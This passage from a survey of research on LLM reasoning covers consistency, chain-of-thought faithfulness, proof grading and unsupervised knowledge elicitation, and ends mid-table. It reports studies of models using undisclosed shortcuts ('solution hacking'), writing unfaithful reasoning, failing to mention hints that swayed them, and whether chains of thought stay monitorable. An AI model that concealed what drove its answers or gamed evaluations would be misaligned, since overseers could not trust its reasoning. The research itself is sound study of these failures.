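The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence because they depend on how Bao and colleagues label contradictory premises. They label every statement about Anne "false" once the premises contradict each other. A model that kept answering "true" would score zero, although its inferences would be valid in classical logic. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) labels such problems "indeterminate" instead. It acknowledges that this is only a scoring convention and that its prompt doesn't tell models to follow it.

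The same doubt applies to GPT-4o, which gave the expected "false" on 56.0% of the questions with contradictory premises. In a typical failure, it was given "A implies B", "A" and "not B", and pointed out the conflict but still concluded B. That inference is valid, although a careful reasoner would probably stop at the conflict. The 56.0% also appears to count questions individually, whereas the smaller models had to get a whole set right. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would pass only about 10% of four-question sets.

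Bao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training. Their results for Qwen2-1.5B show that making a model more consistent can make it less sensitive to its premises:

| Training so far | Original problems | Combined rewrites | Needed rule removed | Contradiction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of checking premises first | 100% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus training for consistency across equivalent rules | 81.2% | 99.3% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
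| Plus rewards for answers that a reasoning program confirms | 100% | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |

The consistency training penalized the model for responding differently to equivalent rules. This made its answers more consistent, but it also made the model less responsive to changes that should have affected them. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the same training raised the score on combined rewrites from 0.6% to 100% and lowered the score on contradictions from 65.6% to 34.4%, but the score with a needed rule removed rose slightly, from 46.0% to 50.3%.

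The perfect scores after the final stage don't establish sound inference either, because the test problems come from the same template as the training problems. Bao and colleagues also report 89.4% accuracy on contradictions from MNLI, an NLI dataset the model hadn't trained on. But that test includes only contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%.

### Belief consistency

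In most of these tests, a model that can't solve the problem also looks inconsistent. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference in July, avoids this by using multiple-choice questions where any option is correct. It then tests whether the model's underlying belief stays consistent as the text continues. In an invented example, a model might choose one of three equally suitable rooms for a meeting, and it would fail only if its later answers didn't fit that choice.

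Size alone did not make models' beliefs more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency don't necessarily go together. A model can stick to a position while drawing bad conclusions from it.

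## Do the written reasoning steps support the answer?

A chain of thought gives researchers more to check than an answer does. They can ask three separate questions about it:

- Does each step follow from the premises and the earlier steps? (step validity)
- Do the steps lead to the answer the model gives? (agreement between steps and answer)
- Does the text reflect what actually produced the answer? (faithfulness)

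Suppose the premises are that every cat is a mammal, every cat has whiskers, and Tom is a cat. Asked whether Tom is a mammal, a model writes:

1. Tom is a cat, and every cat has whiskers, so Tom has whiskers.
2. Every cat has whiskers and is a mammal, so everything with whiskers is a mammal.
3. Tom has whiskers, so Tom is a mammal. The answer is yes.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is each step valid? | No | Step 2 is invalid, because the premises leave room for a whiskered fish. Steps 1 and 3 are valid. |
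| Do the steps agree with the answer? | Yes | Step 3 concludes that Tom is a mammal, and the answer is "yes". |
| Is the text faithful? | Unknown | The model may have relied on the whiskers, or it may have known that cats are mammals and added an argument afterwards. |

The answer is correct, and the premises entail it without any mention of whiskers. A solver that compares only answers with premises, like the one used on the case files, would report no error. If the model had written the same steps and then answered "no", step 2 would still be the only invalid step, but the answer would no longer match the steps.

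Written reasoning can also be valid or faithful without being both. If a model actually used the bad argument about whiskers, the text is faithful but invalid. A model may also recall an answer and then write a valid proof that it didn't use to reach that answer.

### Checking steps against a known proof

Steps are easiest to check when the proof is already known. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset of such problems called PrOntoQA. Their program creates a chain of categories, such as "every cat is a carnivore" and "every carnivore is a mammal", derives a proof from it, and puts everything into simple sentences. Some versions use made-up names like "wumpus" so that general knowledge can't help. Because the sentences are so simple, another program can turn a model's reasoning back into logic and check three things about each step:

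- **Validity.** The step follows from earlier ones.
- **Atomicity.** It applies only one rule. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
- **Utility.** It belongs to the known proof. "Fae is a mammal" is valid but no help if the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous.

The strongest model tested was a 2022 version of OpenAI's InstructGPT. On five-step problems with made-up names, about 93% of its steps were valid by the rule used to build the problems, and about 6% were invalid. When its proofs failed, they most often first went wrong at a valid step that led away from the goal. So the model could reach a wrong answer even when nearly every step in its reasoning was valid.

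Across 48 experiments, answer accuracy tracked proof accuracy well only when Saparov and He also accepted proofs that skipped steps or used an extra rule. They concluded that answer accuracy was a good measure of reasoning on this task.

On harder problems, the written steps support correct answers less reliably. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step. The models trained only on valid solutions with at most 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, 58.0% of the answers were correct, but 31.6% of those correct answers had an invalid derivation, so about 40% of all answers were correct and had a valid derivation. More than half of the invalid derivations had no errors of syntax or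 arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

Some of the correct answers were probably luck. Every result in iGSM is a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on derivations taken from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid derivation, yet it answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. It did best on short problems and got only about 20% right at 15 operations. Its derivations were about the wrong quantities, so the model must have found the correct answers in some other way.

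Automatic checkers can accept wrong steps and reject sound ones. The iGSM checker ignores which operation combines two quantities, so a derivation that adds where it should multiply can pass. PrOntoQA's checker counts any sentence it can't parse as incorrect. Most theorems have many proofs, so a step that doesn't appear in the reference proof may still be sound.

### Human graders and model judges

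Human graders can follow an argument that isn't in the answer key, but they may disagree about how serious a gap is. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

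Research mathematics has the same difficulty. In First Proof, a 2026 test with previously unseen problems, graders accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix. Some answers were borderline by that standard, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

An older study by Liu and colleagues tested models on pronoun questions, such as who "she" refers to in a sentence about a cleaner and a farmer. On one set of 50 questions, GPT-3.5 answered 86% correctly without worked examples, but human annotators labeled 60% of its responses self-contradictory. Only 14% of the answers were wrong, so at least 46% of the responses combined a correct answer with faulty reasoning. The model gave its answer first in these runs, so the written reasoning could not have produced it. On the same set, 2% of Claude 3 Opus's responses were self-contradictory when it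 was given worked examples. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 52.2% at detecting self-contradictory reasoning, compared with 66.7% for people, which suggests that people also found the label hard to apply.

Model judges cost less than experts, but they often accept plausible but invalid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts had already checked the proofs, and another model then compared each judge's explanation with the experts' analysis.

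| Judge (July 2026) | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. The models tested would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard for another model to judge.

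For their own scoring, they trained a specialized judge and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. This makes it much harder for an invalid proof to get through. If the checks are independent, an invalid proof with a 60% chance of passing each one passes all eight only 1.7% of the time. But valid proofs are also rejected more often. One with a 95% chance of passing each check passes all eight only 66% of the time.

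Strict judges can reject valid reasoning. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that rejected every invalid proof in a small set of difficult examples. It also raised false alarms, because the underlying model didn't account for certain properties that specialists in some fields take for granted.

Judging also gets harder when a proof deserves partial credit. Ospanov and colleagues measured how well models' grades agreed with experts' grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with ordinary prompting, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Some models' errors were mostly too generous, and Kimi-K2.5's grades were about two points too high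 on average. The study used only six underlying problems, so small differences between models mean little.

### Finding the wrong step

A judge can correctly reject a proof and still blame the wrong step. Step-level benchmarks therefore ask where the first error is. One of them, Hard2Verify, contains 200 proofs by frontier models of olympiad-level and Putnam problems, with a human label for each step, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes. (The Putnam is a difficult contest for undergraduates.)

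Models trained to score individual reasoning steps have done poorly at telling correct steps from wrong ones. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the best of them score between 0.35 and 0.60 on balanced F1, which combines the share of correct steps accepted with the share of wrong steps rejected. Random guessing would score 0.50.

General-purpose models do better on other sets. *FaithSieve* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 judging a whole proof in one pass with a system that also breaks the proof into parts and gathers formal evidence about them. The first figure in each cell is for deciding whether the proof is correct, and the second is for also finding the first wrong step.

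| Proofs | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with formal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 88.3% / 72.3% | 93.7% / 81.4% |
| University problems | 87.0% / 75.0% | 92.5% / 84.5% |

On the olympiad problems, GPT-5.4 alone reached the right verdict but misidentified where the error was in 16% of cases. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs, so errors by current models may be harder to find.

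The most serious error in a proof may come long after the first. For example, a proof may contain an early slip in notation and a fatal gap much later. Kong and colleagues therefore had experts read each proof to the end and label easily repairable errors separately from errors that destroy the argument.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on statics, the branch of engineering that deals with forces in structures. The models that solved the most problems were not necessarily the best at finding mistakes in students' work.

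Translating a proof into a formal language lets a program check every step exactly, but the translation can fail. *LeanSide* (2026) converts ordinary proofs into Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete, a false-alarm rate of 27%. It rarely passed a bad proof, so unlike a lenient model judge, it usually errs by flagging correct proofs.

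### Do high answer scores mean good proofs?

In 2025, models scored much higher on answers than on proofs. The best models beat the top 1% of human participants across the competitions in *MathArena* (2025), but scored below 40% on the proofs of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The problems were different, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Scoring the same responses in both ways avoids this problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,528 responses to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", in which a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or assuming a formula at the step the problem was meant to test. A panel of models judged which responses contained solution hacking.

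| Model | Correct answers | Share of those flagged as shortcuts | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but ranks below Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last column. Gemini's advantage may come partly from the method. Gemini was one of the three judges and couldn't judge its own solutions, so they counted as shortcuts only if both other judges agreed, while GPT-5.5's solutions needed just two votes out of three.

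The flags are also error-prone. On solutions that experts had labeled, the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel flagged slightly fewer solutions than the experts did. But shortcuts made up 35% of that set. At the same error rates, false alarms outnumber missed shortcuts whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, so many of the rates in the table could be too high. The false-alarm rate must vary, however, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

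A shortcut can also be a valid argument. In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests numbers in that range and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is right. The last column in the table therefore measures use of an approved method as well as sound reasoning.

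Still, many of the flagged answers seem to have depended on shortcuts. When the researchers told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models gave up on 22.5% of the problems.

Scores for complete proofs in mid-2026 varied with problem difficulty. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 64.5% on undergraduate problems and 48.9% on doctoral exam problems. In June, the best model solved six of the ten research problems in First Proof (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Models have improved quickly since then, so these scores probably understate what the strongest systems can now do.

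### Plausible arguments for incompatible answers

An unfaithful chain of thought can look reasonable on its own. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of unfaithfulness by asking pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?"

For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no". Its written reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" again, but its written reasoning was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered "no" 99% of the time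 to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

The researchers tested 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across similar questions, the model favored "yes" or "no" by at least five points.
3. The question it did worse on was the one where this bias would lead to the wrong answer.

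These conditions exclude occasional contradictions, so the results are not overall contradiction rates. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.5%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.4%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Ambiguous questions could account for the lowest rates. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. An earlier version of the test, with more ambiguous questions, produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

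Even a clear contradiction doesn't prove that the text is unfaithful, because different wording might lead a model to recall different facts and then actually use them. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs differed in the stated facts but not in the argument. But in about 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning also partly predicted the bias.

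Passing the test doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model that always gave opposite answers to the two questions would pass even if its written reasons had nothing to do with how it reached those answers. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

They found a different problem in correct answers to Putnam questions. One question asks which positive whole numbers n give the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which didn't work. It then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upward. The final answer, n = 1, was correct, but the general claim didn't follow from one failed example. In a separate conversation, the same model recognized the step as invalid.

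### Do reasoning models disclose what influenced them?

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by stopping models partway through a chain of thought and asking for the answer. If a model already gives its final answer after the first step, the remaining steps probably didn't determine it. Those steps could still be faithful, because a model could reach an answer first and then accurately write down the reasons for it.

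Another common test adds a hint to the question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in its reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarizes two such studies. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely disclosed hints that had influenced them. In 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on models' internal states. The probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read the whole chain of thought.

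More recent results are better for hints that take work to use. A model can follow "the answer is B" without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its work if the hint hides the answer in an arithmetic expression. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with several kinds of complex hint. The models usually disclosed that they were using the hint, even when they could have decoded it without writing out the steps. They hadn't been told to conceal it, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if instructed or trained to hide its reasons.

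The result also depends on how a study defines "disclosed". Suppose a user says they like option X, and the model mentions this once, then recommends X on other grounds. Many studies would count the reasoning as faithful because it mentions the preference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) is stricter and requires the reasoning to state an intention to tailor the response to the preference. Rates from studies with different rules are therefore not comparable.

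### What does a computer-checked proof settle?

Formal proof checking gives the strongest evidence that reasoning steps are valid. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, following a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995.

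Lean checks all of those 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them to know that each step is valid. The check establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's three standard axioms, but not that the statement expresses what people intended.

A small mistake in the statement could make a valid proof worthless. If someone required n to be greater than 2 and less than 3, the theorem would be trivially true, since no whole number qualifies. If they allowed a to be zero, it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The agents' proof avoids this danger because the statement it proves is a single line that a person wrote. A program also confirmed that this line matches the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Experts can therefore check the meaning of that line instead of the whole proof.

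The intermediate statements matter less for Fermat's theorem. If the agents had named one of them after a famous theorem but written something slightly different, Fermat's theorem would still follow as long as Lean accepted every step. The famous theorem, however, would remain unchecked.

A formal proof can also contain claims that its author hasn't proved. Lean lets people mark these gaps with the word "sorry", and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the finished proof has none. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), models had to prove that two programs behave the same way, and they could leave some claims as assumptions for a solver to confirm. On 146 tasks that two models, Sol and Luna, both passed, Sol wrote 93 proofs without assumptions and Luna wrote two. The conclusion can be secure in both cases because the solver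 confirms the assumptions, but Luna left far more of the reasoning to the solver.

The checking program can have faults too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean accept a very short, false proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Running more than one checker, as Anthropic did with two external programs, can catch such a bug if the checkers don't all share it.

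Lean's check covers only the formal proof, not the reasoning the agents wrote in ordinary language along the way. Anthropic published excerpts of that reasoning and notes that it has not independently verified the mathematics in them. In one excerpt, an agent accepts another agent's correction of its claim about modular functions and abandons the approach that depended on that claim. Lean doesn't use these passages, so mistakes in them don't weaken the finished proof, and the proof doesn't show that the passages are sound.

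## Can consistency stand in for correctness?

Consistency can stand in for correctness only as a way to detect errors. When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers must be wrong, so its contradictions can be used to calculate a minimum number of errors. A model that never contradicts itself can still make any number of errors, because false answers can be consistent with one another. Researchers still rely on consistency when they have no answer key, and they also try to improve models by removing contradictions.

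### How many errors do contradictions prove?

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the negation of each, and contradicts itself on 20 of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, and accuracy is at most 90%. The other 80 pairs could be entirely right or entirely wrong, so accuracy could be as low as 10%. If the model never contradicted itself, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

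If the questions have definite answers and no answer belongs to more than one of the pairs, k contradictory pairs imply at least k errors. When pairs share an answer, there can be fewer errors than pairs. Suppose a model correctly says that Tom is a cat, is a mammal and has fur, but also says that he is a reptile. The reptile answer conflicts with each of the others, so one error produces three contradictory pairs.

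When conflicts overlap or involve more than two answers, the lower bound on the number of errors is the revision cost, the smallest number of answers that must change to remove every contradiction. Correct answers are consistent with each other, so replacing every wrong answer with the correct one removes every contradiction. The number of errors therefore can't be smaller than the revision cost.

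The bound doesn't apply to questions without a definite answer, such as which of two equally good summaries is better. It also fails if the benchmark's builders were wrong about how two questions are related.

### Testing models that people can't grade

Using this bound doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) apply it to questions that people can't answer reliably. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, a team can't win a World Cup without getting through the group stage, so to be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

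One of the systems they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet on 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

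Random sampling can miss such failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to increase the disagreement, and found up to nine times as many large failures as with random sampling. A low violation rate on randomly chosen questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no serious inconsistencies.

The same method works for decisions people disagree about. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether to grant suspects bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases (5%), the model denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Few people would defend both decisions, whatever their views on bail.

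Making a model pass one consistency check doesn't necessarily help it pass others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together, serious violations of the negation rule fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5, but serious disagreements between paraphrases rose from 13 of 104 questions to 18. That increase is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation extended to paraphrases.

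### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Consistency checks are well suited to forecasts because the correct answers don't exist yet. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it without risk.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.6 probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 0.5 probability that it won't, and will trade at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets:

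- One pays $1 if it rains and costs $0.60.
- The other pays $1 if it doesn't rain and costs $0.50.

The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, for a sure gain of $0.10. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader could make a sure gain by buying both tickets instead.

Paleka and colleagues' own metric gives this example a score of only about 0.01, because it assumes a market in which prices move as the trader bets. It also gives higher scores to inconsistencies that involve extreme probabilities. Forecasts of 0.89 for rain and 0.01 for no rain add up to 0.90, so they also miss 1 by 0.10, but their score is about 0.057. The 0.01 implies a 99% chance of rain, which is very different from 89%.

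An inconsistent set of forecasts is an error in the sense that some consistent set would score better whatever happens. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score (lower is better), which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. For example, a model might give rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the average score for the two forecasts from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it rains, and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't.

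The improvement is guaranteed but tiny. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a 0.55 probability of rain is still far too high.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without chains of thought. They compared each forecaster's violations of ten rules with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. A correlation of 1 would mean the violations tracked forecasting errors perfectly. The last row uses errors on MMLU, a general exam for language models, instead of consistency violations.

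| Measure | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional rule requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. Consistency with this rule tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, while consistency with the negation rule was associated with higher accuracy on one set and lower accuracy on the other.

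The combined score tracked accuracy only slightly better than MMLU errors did, so much of the correlation may reflect that stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Another metric, which measures how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from being consistent, tracked accuracy better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers caution that they tested few forecasters, and they left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

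Some rules are less informative than others, partly because a forecaster can satisfy them by answering 50% to every question. Such a forecaster uses no information about the events, but it satisfies seven of the ten rules. For example, its forecasts for an event and its negation always add up to 1. It fails the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On the news questions, the three rules it fails are the three that correlated most strongly with accuracy under the betting metric. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20.

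Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaces its forecasts with consistent ones, much as in the rain example. The new forecasts were more consistent under the rules the program used, but not reliably under other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models therefore doesn't show that making one model more consistent will improve its forecasts.

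### Searching for truth inside a model

Some researchers use consistency to find out what a model knows without asking it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which examines the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a statement. The method has three steps:

1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Is Tom a mammal? Yes" and "Is Tom a mammal? No".
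2. Record the model's internal numbers for each version. Subtract the average for all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the answer word itself makes less difference.
3. Train a probe, a simple classifier that turns these numbers into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe never sees a correct answer. Training instead minimizes this loss, averaged over all the questions:

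(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the "yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "no" version. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by outputting 0.5 every time. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

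Burns and colleagues expect such rules of consistency to single out truth, because most other things a model represents probably don't obey them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy them too. For example, take a probe that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" if the question mentions an animal, and the reverse if it doesn't:

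| Question | Output for "yes" | Output for "no" | Loss | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a cat a mammal? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is a trout a mammal? | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is granite a rock? | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is oxygen a metal? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe has a perfect loss but gets only two of the four questions right. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a probe, because that depends on which features are easiest to read from the model's internal numbers. But in several experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and similar methods picked out whatever feature was most prominent, such as whether a statement agreed with the opinion of a character in the prompt.

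Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, trace the problem to an assumption in CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the word "yes" or "no". CCS then relies on truth being the next most prominent difference, which it may not be. To reduce the influence of other prominent features, they sort the pairs into clusters and subtract the averages within each cluster.

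### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement to logical consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples and searches for labels that maximize

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets its weight. Suppose the examples are "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "9 + 4 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 14", and the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The labels "true, false, true, false" and "true, false, false, true" both satisfy the rule, but only the first set is easy to predict, because it fits correct arithmetic and the second fits no familiar idea.

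The search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. When a new label contradicts an old one, the program tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score. It sometimes accepts a lower overall score so that it doesn't get stuck early. Wen and colleagues then trained models on the resulting labels:

| Task (Llama 3 models) | Trained on people's or gold labels | Trained on ICM labels | CCS |
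|---|---|---|---|
| Judging math solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

These results are impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, but logical consistency explains only part of them. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, but on the task of choosing responses, the method nearly always ended up giving every example the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that the rule mainly prevents this uniform labeling. However, the rule for math solutions, read literally, still allows a program to label every solution "false".

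ICM can only find concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model doesn't associate the sun with good poems. The 2026 paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical account of this limit, in which such methods succeed when the model's existing expectations already approximate the data well.

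Later work found simpler methods that do about as well as ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one, a model labels a set of examples, then labels them all again with its own first labels shown as worked examples. This produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested this relabeling method, CCS and others under harder conditions, though they didn't test ICM itself. No method was reliable under any of them:

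- **A more prominent feature.** When the prompt for a math problem included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
- **Unbalanced examples.** The methods had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets that were at least 99% safe. All but one ranked a random pair correctly at most 75% of the time. The exception, which reached 87% with a larger model, learned from correct labels on an easier task.
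- **Questions without a factual answer.** The methods were about as confident about political value judgments as about math.

The obvious use for these methods is on questions where nobody has the correct answers, so labels that are consistent but wrong could go unnoticed. For example, a model could consistently label statements by political leaning rather than by truth.

When some correct answers are available, researchers can learn how much weight to give consistency. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on answers marked right or wrong to estimate how likely a new answer is to be correct. The program combines the language model's internal signals with evidence about whether the reasoning steps support the conclusion. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier methods, with an average relative improvement of 3.1%. That gain comes from the whole system,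 so it doesn't measure how much consistency contributed.

### When does repair spread an error?

Another approach is to detect contradictions and change some of the answers. The program has to choose which ones, and a natural rule is to change those in which the model is least confident. Here is what that rule does in two invented cases:

| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | After repair | Correct answer |
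|---|---|---|---|---|
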